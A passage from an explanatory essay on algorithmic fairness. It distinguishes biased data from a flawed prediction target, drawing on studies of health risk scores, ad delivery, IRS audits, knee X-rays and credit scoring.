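Other data show a similar pattern. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found racial bias in models that used a nationally representative survey to predict who would have high medical expenses. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a metric called AEq to compare high-risk black and white patients. The groups differed significantly when predicted costs determined who was high-risk, but not when predicted chronic conditions did.

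Direct evidence about care-management scores is still limited. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas, Flores and colleagues, 2023), a review for the US government, screened 11,500 citations and found 17 eligible studies of how health algorithms affect racial disparities. Only one, the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, concerned care-management scores, and the reviewers rated its risk of bias as moderate. The manufacturer's replication makes the study's finding more convincing than a result from a single hospital would be, but much of what people say about these scores is still based on that one paper.

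Researchers have also asked what to do when cost is the only target available. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes advice from a guide by Obermeyer and colleagues that developers should focus on the target, because a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever features it uses. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that the choice of features can still matter a great deal. Among models that predicted a proxy, a simple one found more high-need patients than a complex one at every programme size tested, probably because some features help predict spending by indicating who can easily get care. Removing those features makes the model worse at predicting cost but better at finding sick people.

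A model that predicts something other than cost can still score patients badly. The US Veterans Health Administration uses models that predict hospitalisation and death over 90 days and one year. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* reports an unpublished analysis suggesting that they may miss black veterans at high risk of dying within a year. The one-year mortality model relies heavily on age, and black veterans die younger on average. If the analysis is right, the model has a reasonable target but predicts it badly for black veterans, which is a different fault from the care-management algorithm's.

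### A job advert that fewer women saw

In another well-known case, the price of advertising seems to have caused the harm. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The website ran an advert on Facebook in 191 countries and asked for it to go to both men and women, but Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. Among people aged 25 to 34, men saw it 662,996 times and women 495,996 times.

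Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, at a rate of 0.167% against 0.131%, so the system had probably not learned that women were less interested. Women were also at least as active on Facebook. Lambrecht and Tucker then checked whether the system might have learned local prejudice. The gap was not significantly different in countries where women had more education or were more likely to work, although these figures were missing for over half the countries.

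They concluded that women probably saw fewer adverts because it cost more to show adverts to them. When a page loads, advertisers bid for the space in an automatic auction, and the result also depends on how likely the user is to click. Facebook's average suggested bid was 45 cents, but its suggestions were about 5 cents higher for women, and women aged 25 to 44 were especially expensive. Shops may have good reason to pay more to reach women, since data from one online retailer showed that women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men who clicked to buy something.

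The careers website set the same maximum bid for everyone, at first 20 cents a click. Suppose a shop selling coat racks bids 25 cents for a woman's click and 15 cents for a man's. If the adverts are otherwise equally attractive to the platform, it will show the careers advert to the man and the shop's advert to the woman. The shop's bids can therefore affect who hears about engineering jobs, though neither advertiser intends it.

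This mechanism does not depend on biased records. An auction designed to find cheap clicks gives no weight to whether women hear about a career, even if its prices are correct and its predictions of clicks are accurate. Lambrecht and Tucker add that publishing the code would not have alerted regulators to the problem, because they would have seen only an attempt to keep advertisers' costs down.

The price explanation is plausible but unproven. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they could not observe the delivery algorithm. The website paid almost exactly the same for men's and women's clicks, about 12 cents. Lambrecht and Tucker think this may be because it lost the more expensive auctions for women. Smaller campaigns on Google, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men than women. On Instagram, though, men clicked more often than women,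 so the system's predictions about clicks may have contributed there.

### Whose success?

The care-management algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and it did that badly for black patients. But *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers predict cost because they want to reduce total spending. For these developers, cost is the outcome of interest rather than a proxy for something else.

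Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice to predict total costs was reasonable up to a point. They also note that care-management programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs might therefore have been a better target even for a health system that cared only about money.

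Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a case in which the target does suit the owner. A company promotes the employees who an algorithm predicts will contribute most to profit. Two black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, are not promoted. The algorithm predicted that Lakisha was more likely than her colleagues to have children and Jamal more likely to have to care for elderly relatives, either of which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is not biased, because it maximises profit as intended.

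Kasy argues that most existing definitions of bias support the economist. Under these definitions, a company is biased if it turns down people from one group who would be more profitable than those it accepts from another. A company that maximises profit perfectly will pass this test, no matter how unequal the results. Kasy would instead judge the decisions by how they affect the welfare of the people subject to them, giving more weight to those who are worse off. The promotion algorithm could easily fail that test.

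The disagreement is about whose interests count, and better measurement would not resolve it. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) also distinguish a private designer's objective from the welfare of society in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They complain that research on algorithmic bias often assumes that the designer shares society's preferences.

From the company's point of view, the promotion algorithm contains no mistake. Calling its definition of success flawed means claiming that promotions ought to serve employees as well as owners. This may be true, but establishing it requires a law or an argument about what employers owe their staff. The definition of a flawed objective allows for that argument, because the outcome of interest is what a decision *ought* to serve, which may not be what the owner wants. Anyone who calls an objective flawed should therefore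 specify whose interests it fails. For example, the delivery of the careers advert failed the women who never saw it and the advertiser, which wanted to reach both sexes, but it may have suited Facebook.

People can also disagree about a target when profit isn't a motive. Coots and colleagues describe two kinds of model for choosing whom to screen for lung cancer: one predicts who will develop cancer, and the other predicts how many years of life screening would save. Predicting years saved seems closer to the purpose of screening. But black Americans have shorter lives on average, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and geography, so this target may give them lower priority because of existing disadvantages. Predicting cancer avoids that problem, but it treats finding a tumour in someone with five years left to live as equal to finding one in someone with thirty.

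## How to tell which fault is at work

The lender's scores for groups B and C were both 14.5%, but only B's files contained mistakes. A score does not show which kind of fault caused it. To find out, someone has to change one part of how the model is built, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the harm goes away.

### Two substitution tests

The *perfect-records test* is to keep the same target and imagine that the lender has an accurate record of it for every applicant, including those it turned away. If the harm would then disappear, the data are at fault. This is mostly a thought experiment, although a lender can approximate it by rechecking a sample of its files.

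The *changed-target test* trains the model on the same people and records, but to predict something else about them. If the harm shrinks, the original objective is probably at fault.

Correcting 45 wrong records removes group B's disadvantage, so the fault affecting group B is in the data. The care-management algorithm already had accurate cost records, and changing its target reduced the disparity, so its fault was in the objective.

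The changed-target test is easy to misread because a new target comes with new records, which may be more accurate than the old ones. If the lender switched from predicting missed payments to predicting court judgments for debt, B's disadvantage might vanish because courts keep better records. The lender would then blame its choice of target when it only needed to correct its files. Starting with the perfect-records test is therefore safer.

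That test can also show that the fault is in the target when the data appear to be to blame, as with the pneumonia model that recommended sending asthma patients home. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, points out that there is no reason to think anyone had miscounted the deaths. The model predicted who would die under the care patients actually received, which was more intensive for those with asthma. Doctors wanted to know who would be most at risk if everyone received the same care, so perfect records would not have fixed the model.

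Choosing a different column would not have helped either, because no file records what would have happened to a patient under different treatment. Collecting such records would mean withholding special care from people with asthma. The hospital would have to estimate the risk from the records it has, using assumptions about how treatment affects survival.

### Adding up the error

When both faults are present, it helps to know how large each one is. Suppose the lender still predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind, but what matters is whether the loan loses money. In group B, 10% of borrowers fall 90 days behind. Three in ten of those borrowers later catch up and pay the interest they owe, so 7% of the loans lose money. The files wrongly show 14.5% of borrowers falling behind. The model learned from a limited number of these files and gives a score of 15%.

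If Y* is 1 for a loan that loses money, the total error is the sum of three gaps:

score − P(Y* = 1 \| X) = [score − P(Ỹ = 1 \| X)] + [P(Ỹ = 1 \| X) − P(Y = 1 \| X)] + [P(Y = 1 \| X) − P(Y* = 1 \| X)]

In percentage points, this is 15 − 7 = 0.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 8.

| Gap | Calculation | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation gap | 15% − 14.5% | 0.5 points | More files of the same kind, or a rule that fits them better |
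| Record gap | 14.5% − 10% | 4.5 points | More accurate records |
| Target gap | 10% − 7% | 3 points | A different target |

More data of the same kind can shrink only the estimation gap. A rate estimated from about 5,000 files typically has an error of half a point. With 500,000 files, the typical estimation error would fall to about a twentieth of a point, but the total error would still be about 7.5 points because the rate the lender is estimating is twice as high as it should be.

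The lender refuses anyone with a score above about 14.3%, so it turns B away. Closing the record gap alone would lower B's score to 10.5%, and closing the target gap alone would lower it to 12%. Either repair would get B its loans, even though one gap is larger than the other, so a repair can reverse a decision without fixing the main fault.

Errors from biased data and a flawed definition of success can partly cancel out. Suppose 10% of borrowers fall behind but the files show only 8%, and the outcome the model should predict happens to 7%. A model that matched the files exactly would give a score 1 point too high. Correcting the files would raise the score to 10% and triple the error to 3 points.

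Explaining a difference between groups requires calculating the gaps separately for each group. If borrowers in group A catch up as often as those in B, the target gap is 3 points for both, which makes the lender too cautious with everyone but doesn't add to B's disadvantage.

These calculations need information that the lender's files may not contain: a reliable check on some of the records for the record gap, and some measure of the outcome of interest for the target gap. Both sides of each subtraction must also be in the same units. Illnesses and dollars are not, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill patients with the same score were.

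### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

An experiment with knee X-rays was close to the changed-target test, and it also varied the training sample. In the United States, black patients with damaged knees report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to doctors. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress. Or doctors might be missing some of the damage, since the standard scale for grading X-rays was developed decades ago in white British populations.

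The researchers trained a neural network, a program that can learn patterns directly from images, to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 patients who were not in the training data. On a 100-point scale, black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Differences in the doctors' grades accounted for 9% of this gap, whereas differences in the network's scores accounted for 43%. The network's scores also accounted for more of the extra pain among people on lower incomes (32%, against 16% for the doctors' grades) and people without a college degree (30% against 8%).

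To see how much the sample mattered, the researchers trained a network on data with every black patient removed and compared it with networks trained on five samples of the same size that included black patients. The network trained without black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the doctors' grades did, while the others explained 4.9 times as much on average. By this measure, about a third of the improvement came from replacing the grades with a network trained on pain, and two-thirds came from including black patients.

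That split might be different if the changes were made in the opposite order. A more diverse sample might do little for a network that learned to copy the doctors' grades, because the network would also learn to miss what the doctors miss. The researchers did train a network to predict the grades, as a check on their methods, and it reproduced them closely. But they did not report how much of the pain gap that network explained, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the new target from the effect of using a network.

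The researchers found that the network predicted pain better than the grades did among black patients alone and among other patients alone. This suggests that it was not just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for black patients. They could not tell what it was detecting in the knee. In a simulation, using its scores to decide who might be eligible for surgery raised the share of black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%, but nobody has shown that these patients would benefit from an operation.

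### Tax audits with two different goals

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues varied the target more cleanly. They estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. The disparity was concentrated among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

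Audit files usually have selective labels, because the IRS finds mistakes only on the returns it examines. But the IRS also audits some returns at random for research, which largely avoids the problem. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits.

They simulated audits of 1.45% of the people claiming the credit, with two targets. One was the total tax a person had underreported. The other was the amount of tax credits a person had wrongly claimed, which public documents describe as the focus of the main IRS programme for auditing this group. For each target, they simulated an "oracle" that knew the true amounts and a model that predicted them from information available before an audit.

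| How claimants are selected | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers audited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 points |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 points |
| Overclaimed credits, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 points |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 points |
| Total underreported tax, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 points |

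Changing the target reversed the disparity, for both the oracle and the model. The people who underreported the most tax were disproportionately not black, and they often had business income and hid so much of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim. Such mistakes can produce a large overclaim of credits but a smaller loss of tax overall. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that one cause of these mistakes is the rule against claiming an unmarried partner's child, since black Americans are less likely to be married.

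The target explains only part of the disparity. An oracle targeting overclaimed credits would still have produced a difference of 1.08 points, so the remaining 0.88 points of the actual disparity must have another source. Elzayn and colleagues found some evidence that the available features are less informative about black taxpayers. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and these more often lacked the father's details when the taxpayer was black.

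Even a model trained on perfect records of past cases can still mispredict new ones, so the difference between the oracle and the model measures all prediction error, not only the error from biased data. The table also shows that the effect of this error on black taxpayers depended on what the model was predicting. When the target was overclaimed credits, using predictions instead of the oracle raised their audit rate from 2.31% to 2.84%. When the target was total tax, it lowered the rate from 0.74% to 0.45%.

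This is strong evidence that the target matters, but it comes from a simulation. The IRS keeps the details of how it selects returns confidential, and the researchers had to rely on estimates of race. Changing the target would also raise the share of these audits that involve claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing such a claimant cost $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, though the IRS would probably have to conduct fewer audits at first.

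Other design choices can matter too. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), which also used random tax audits, found that more flexible models shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Neither substitution test covers model flexibility.

### Checking for a forbidden prediction

Most organisations have no oracle and no good measure of the outcome of interest. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test that needs neither. It checks whether a model's scores predict acceptable outcomes better than they predict something forbidden, such as race.

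The analyst first chooses one or more acceptable stand-ins for the outcome of interest and one forbidden quantity. On a separate part of the data, the analyst converts the model's scores into probabilities for each of these quantities. The analyst then calculates how wrong each probability was for each person. One common measure is the log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. With several acceptable outcomes, the analyst ranks each person's losses from smallest to largest and averages the forbidden quantity's rank across people. Shuffling the losses many times shows how high that average could be by chance. The model passes if the forbidden quantity's average rank is significantly higher than chance would explain.

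Coston tried this on records from American law schools. A model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which it predicted worse than all three outcomes for 45.7% of people. It failed for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91% of people.

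The figure for race is less alarming than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A useless model that gave everyone a 93% chance of being white would have a loss of −ln(0.93), or 0.07, for each white person, while giving everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades would produce a loss of 0.69 on grades. Race could easily be the best-predicted quantity for most people even if the scores contained no information about it. Coston also tested a version of the model trained to hide race. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary model, but it also failed.

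There is better evidence that the ordinary model's scores were closely related to race. Given one white and one non-white person at random, it gave the white person the higher score 89% of the time. Given one person with above-median first-year grades and one with below-median grades, it ranked them correctly only 63% of the time.

Coston stresses that failing the test is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small. The test was also applied to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It could not establish that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted whether someone was under 25. COMPAS also narrowly failed the comparison with race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Even a clear pass would have been limited evidence, because it would have shown only that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted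 race, and re-arrest may be a poor measure of crime.

The test also can't show which fault is responsible. A model that keeps failing on large samples may have the wrong training target, or the task may be unsuitable for prediction. Coston suggests that if a model trained on a different outcome would pass, the task may be sound and the original target may be the problem. This is a version of the changed-target test.

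### What writers mean by "label bias"

Researchers often use terms that blur the difference between the two faults. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* defines label bias as systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest, and applies the term to both arrest records and medical spending. Mhasawade and colleagues use it to mean that the relationship between the label and the outcome of interest differs between groups. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "target variable bias" but lists "label bias" among its keywords.

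Tal uses the phrase more narrowly. Tal call it a *data acquisition error* when a clerk enters a positive test result as negative. A test that misses the disease causes *label bias*, as does an unrepresentative sample. If the labels are right but record something other than what doctors want to know, the problem is *target specification bias*. In the lender's sum, data acquisition errors and label bias belong to the record gap, except for chance errors in the sample, and target specification bias is the target gap.

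"Measurement bias" is just as ambiguous. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), a retitled version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, uses the term for both choosing labels and measuring them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* applies it to proxies that depend on a sensitive trait, and classes it as a bias in data generation. Under that definition, the care-management algorithm had a data problem. Readers therefore have to look at a paper's examples to tell which fault it is about.

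### The argument that the distinction collapses

Some of this overlap may reflect a real difficulty in telling the two faults apart. There is a serious argument that a wrong target is just one kind of bad data. It draws on measurement theory, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought from the social sciences to the study of algorithms.

1. The things that decisions are meant to serve, such as health or good teaching, are *constructs*. Nobody can observe them directly.
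2. Any recorded quantity that stands in for a construct is therefore a measurement of it, and like all measurements it contains error. Medical spending, for instance, equals a person's illness, expressed in dollars, plus an error.
3. A target is wrong when this error is systematic, as when spending understates illness more for black patients than for white patients.
4. Labels that systematically mismeasure what they are supposed to measure are biased data.
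5. So every wrong target is a case of biased data.

In the lender's calculation, the argument amounts to leaving out the true rate of missed payments. The total error between the files and the outcome of interest is still 7.5 points, but it is no longer split into a record gap of 4.5 points and a target gap of 3 points.

Biased data can also be redescribed as a flawed definition of success. The lender's model for group B predicted well who would be *recorded* as falling behind. If that was its target, every label was correct and the lender's only mistake was choosing the wrong target.

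Jacobs and Wallach describe a case that fits either description. The British benefits system Universal Credit measured a claimant's income over one-month periods. If someone received £1,000 in wages on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall within the same period, and the system would treat the person as earning £2,000 a month. One could say that the system measured monthly wages incorrectly, or that it accurately measured the wrong quantity, the total payments received in each period.

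Treating both faults as measurement error can also be useful. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proposes a statistical model of how the recorded outcome relates to the true one. In its main example, survey data show whether people have been diagnosed with diabetes, but not whether they have the disease. Researchers could apply a method like this to a wrong target as well as to faulty records, if they know enough about how the recorded and true outcomes are related.

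### Who has to decide what

The argument that a wrong target is a data problem is weak because it depends on what the data are "supposed to measure". Medical spending records are accurate if the algorithm's goal is to predict spending, and they contain an error only if someone has decided that it should measure illness. People must therefore choose the right target before they can treat a wrong one as a data problem, and they can't make that choice by checking records.

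Calling both faults data problems also makes it harder to see who should act. A clerk with access to bank statements can find out which of group B's 45 borrowers really repaid, and people who disagree about lending policy will accept the answer. An auditor who checked the hospital's spending records just as carefully would find nothing to correct. Only someone with authority over the programme could decide to target illness instead of spending. Better birth records might help the IRS predict overclaimed credits more fairly, but the IRS would still have to decide whether to focus on credits or on total unpaid tax.

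Tal argues that calling every label a "proxy" would obscure the particular problems of substituting one kind of thing for another, such as cost for illness, and the particular solutions to them. The word could apply to every label, since no recorded quantity is identical to what people want to know. Replacing cost with a measure of illness can fix the care-management algorithm, but it would not fix the pneumonia model, which already predicted the right kind of event.

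The argument for treating the two faults as one borrows Jacobs and Wallach's framework, but they do not support it. They warn that people who confuse a construct with its measurement will find it harder to notice when the two don't match. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), which builds on their work, gives the example of measuring "employee quality" by past salary. An employer who treats quality and salary as the same thing has no reason to ask whether some good employees were underpaid.

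### When nobody agrees on the outcome

Whether the fault lies in the data or in the definition of success can depend on what the model is meant to predict. The makers of COMPAS defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If the model is meant to predict arrest, the police records may be accurate, and the objection is that arrest is the wrong thing to predict. If it is meant to predict crime, the same records are biased data, because the police miss some offenders and arrest members of some groups more readily than others. A developer can settle the matter by writing down whether the model is meant to predict arrest or crime.

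Disagreement about the outcome of interest itself is a harder problem. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. They distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed idea from disputes about which idea to adopt, and regard the second kind as disputes about values. Good teaching may be contested in the same way. Many American school districts judge teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. People who think a teacher's job is to raise scores may see only a measurement problem, such as how to divide the credit between two teachers who share a class, but others who think teaching should also foster curiosity will say the districts are measuring the wrong thing, even if they measure it accurately.

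In such cases people can disagree even about the size of the total error. Suppose a debt adviser considers a loan bad if it loses money or if the borrower can repay it only by going without food or heating. By this definition, 16% of group B's loans are bad. The estimation gap is still 0.5 points and the record gap is still 4.5, but the target gap is 10 − 16 = −6, so the total is −1. The lender's score of 15% is therefore 8 points too high by the lender's definition and 1 point too low by the adviser's. Correcting B's records would bring the score closer to the lender's figure but further from the adviser's.

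The perfect-records test still works here, because the lender and the adviser can agree on who fell 90 days behind. The changed-target test can show the results of each definition, but not which definition is right. Elzayn and colleagues calculated whom the IRS would audit under each goal and recommended giving more weight to total unpaid tax. They also note that Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits first.

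## Credit scoring

The lender in the examples so far is invented, but studies of real consumer credit have found both faults. American credit scores are less reliable for some groups because those groups' credit files contain less useful information. A British lender turned away profitable customers because it rewarded its staff for the wrong result.

### How a score is built

A credit score is a three-digit number that estimates how likely someone is to fall seriously behind on debts. VantageScore (2022), which produces a common American score, calls a past borrower "bad" if any debt became 90 or more days overdue. It calls a past borrower "good" if no payment was ever more than 30 days late, so someone whose worst delay was 60 days is neither.

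The company also has to choose an observation window, the period over which it watches for missed payments. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) counts a mortgage as a default if the borrower falls 90 days behind within 24 months of taking it out, and notes that the most widely used scores predict the same outcome. VantageScore offers lenders a tool that follows loans for 6, 12 or 24 months and counts defaults in several ways, from a payment 30 days late to bankruptcy. A looser definition catches more of the people who are heading for serious trouble with their debts, but also many who forgot a bill. Blattner and Nelson (2021) compared several definitions in *How Costly is Noise?* and chose 90 days because one missed credit card payment is a poor guide to whether someone will default on a mortgage.

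To turn a predicted probability p into points, scoring companies usually take the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a company uses this formula:

score = 600 + 40 × log₂(odds ÷ 6), where odds = (1 − p) ÷ p

A score of 600 means six good borrowers for each bad one, and every extra 40 points doubles those odds. A lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one breaks even at six to one, so its cut-off is 600. Group A, with a predicted default rate of 10%, scores 623. Group B, with a predicted rate of 14.5%, scores 599, one point below the cut-off.

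A cut-off can also set the price of a loan. Cutts (2025), in a white paper for a trade association, reports that dropping into a lower band of scores can raise the charges on an American mortgage by up to 0.625% of the loan, or $1,250 on a $200,000 loan. Conventional models give no score at all to people who have less than six months of credit history or whose files have not been updated in the past six months, according to a white paper from VantageScore (2022).

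### Thin files and noisy scores

Blattner and Nelson asked whether scores predict default equally well for everyone. They linked 2009–2017 credit reports on 50 million Americans to property records and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and combined all minorities into one group. "Low-income" applicants were the quarter with the lowest estimated incomes.

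Because of selective labels, nobody knows whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have paid the mortgage. But more than 90% of applicants had some other kind of borrowing, so the researchers checked whether they fell 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity loans in the next two years. Among people who got mortgages, this measure was closely related to mortgage default.

They judged the scores mainly by a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes. (An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021),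 gives 5% and 10%, which match the results of the paper's separate statistical model of lending.)

A model fitted mostly to the majority could cause a gap like this, as with the smile detector that missed women's smiles. To check, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried fitting a separate model to each group and, in another test, reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally, but neither changed the gap much. The same facts predicted default in similar ways in every group, so a model designed for minority borrowers was little better than a shared one. In Chen and colleagues' terms, most of the gap was noise, which neither a more flexible model nor more records of the same kind can remove.

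Much of the noise came from thin files, which are credit reports with few accounts or a short history. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts and about twice as likely to have a serious default on file. Scores are also less accurate for people with past defaults. Blattner told Stanford HAI that for someone with one credit card and no mortgage, a single default several years ago may have little predictive value.

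Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' credit files into nine types by thickness, past defaults and whether the person had ever had a mortgage. Differences between groups in the mix of file types accounted for 46% to 53% of the gaps in AUC. The rest was concentrated among people with no defaults on file, whose first default was harder to predict if they belonged to a disadvantaged group. One possible reason was that these groups borrow more from payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday loan records did not narrow the gap. Another is that their incomes are less stable. If so, some of the noise would remain even with complete files.

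Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about what better models can achieve. They found that a machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled low-quality data better. The two results are not strictly contradictory, since a new model could improve predictions for a disadvantaged group while remaining more accurate for everyone else.

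### What equally precise scores would change

Noise is as likely to raise a person's score as to lower it, so it may not be obvious why it should lead to more refusals. The reason is that a sensible lender relies less on a score it cannot trust. Suppose applicants of a certain kind have an average creditworthiness of 560 points, and one of them has a score of 640. The lender's best estimate for that person is

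estimate = 560 + w × (640 − 560), with w = V ÷ (V + N)

where V is the variance of true creditworthiness among these applicants and N is the variance of the noise in their scores. Let true creditworthiness have a standard deviation of 40 points, so V is 1,600. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points, w is 0.8, the estimate is 624, and the applicant gets the loan. If the noise is 2.2 times as large, w falls to 0.45 and the estimate to 596, which is below the cut-off of 600. When a group's average is below the cut-off, noise hides its best borrowers.

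The figure of 2.2 is Blattner and Nelson's estimate of how much noisier scores are for minority applicants than for others. They used it in a model of mortgage lending, which they fitted partly using the way banks lend more freely just before government inspections of their lending to local communities. In the model, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Making the scores equally precise raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

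According to the paper's abstract, making credit scores equally precise across groups could cut disparities in approval by about half for disadvantaged groups, but this holds only for minority applicants. For low-income applicants, approvals rose by just 0.8 points, partly because the more precise scores also identified some applicants who should not have had loans. The estimates depend on simplifying assumptions, including perfect competition between lenders and normally distributed risk.

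This simulation is close to a perfect-records test, which supplies an accurate label for every applicant. Accurate labels would not add information to a thin file, so the simulation also has to make the features equally informative. Minority applicants' disadvantage then shrinks by half with the target unchanged, so that half is due to faulty data. Blattner and Nelson also repeated their accuracy comparison with a broader measure of default that covered every type of loan on file, and got very similar results. This is only a mild change of target, but it suggests that the noise does not depend on one particular definition of default.

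The problem can also sustain itself, because people who cannot get credit cannot build the records that would show they deserve it. Blattner suggested that banks could lend to some people with low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do.

### Differences in average scores

Noise is separate from the large differences in average scores. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit reports to census and tax records for over 25 million people, so they did not have to guess race from names or addresses. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last comes from Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues and covers mortgages made between 2004 and 2021.

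| Group | Average score in 2020 | Had a debt 90+ days overdue by age 30 | Fell behind within four years, starting from a score of 650 | Mortgages in default within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 20% | 39% | 1.8% |
| White | 719 | 36% | 47% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% | not given | 5.5% |
| Black | 621 | 73% | 61% | 8.3% |

Bakker and colleagues trace the racial gap in credit scores mainly to missed payments in early adulthood. The gap between black and white people was 95 points at age 25 and still 92 points at age 60. Income differences accounted for only about 15% of the black-white difference in repayment, and income and wealth together accounted for at most about a third of the differences between groups. Missing credit files do not explain the gap, since about 91% of Americans have a credit report by age 30, with little difference between races.

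The fourth column shows that among people aged 35 to 42 with the same score of 650, black borrowers were more likely than white borrowers to fall behind later, the opposite of what one would expect if scores exaggerated black borrowers' risk. According to VantageScore's *Lender FAQs*, the company's tests show that people with similar scores default at similar rates whatever protected group they belong to. Bakker and colleagues reproduced an earlier VantageScore result of this kind and found that it arose mainly because the company had used ZIP codes as a proxy for race. Few ZIP codes contain people of only one race, so comparing them understates differences between races.

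Noise alone could produce the pattern. In the lending example, the best estimate for a person with a score of 640 was below 640 because the group's average was lower. For a person with the same score in a group averaging 700, the best estimate would be above 640. Blattner and Nelson showed in simulations that noisy scores can give this result without systematic error against either group.

More precise scores could therefore help many creditworthy black applicants without closing the gap in averages. In the example, greater precision raised one applicant's estimate from 596 to 624 but left the group's average at 560. If the missed payments are recorded correctly, most of the gap in average scores would remain under the perfect-records test. Black borrowers as a whole would then be like group C, whose accurate records reflected an unequal past, though individual borrowers with thin files would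 still be harmed by a data fault.

The most common overdue debts in the study were phone, television, electricity and gas bills, followed by medical bills. Missed payments on mortgages, credit cards and car loans were much rarer. A mortgage lender might reasonably question whether unpaid phone bills are the right target, and could test a different one by training the model on mortgage defaults alone. The last column of the table suggests that a gap would remain, but it covers only people approved for mortgages.

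### A lender that rewarded the wrong result

The clearest evidence of a flawed objective in lending comes from human decisions, not an algorithm's. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a British company that made small, expensive loans to people with poor credit. The average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual interest rate of 663%. Loan examiners in the company's branches could accept or reject a first-time applicant but had no say over the amount or the price.

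The examiners' bonuses rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted within the first few months. But the company made most of its money later, when customers "topped up" their loans or took out new ones. Repayment of the original loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. The company could hardly wait to see the long-run profit before paying bonuses, since 62% of examiners left within six months.

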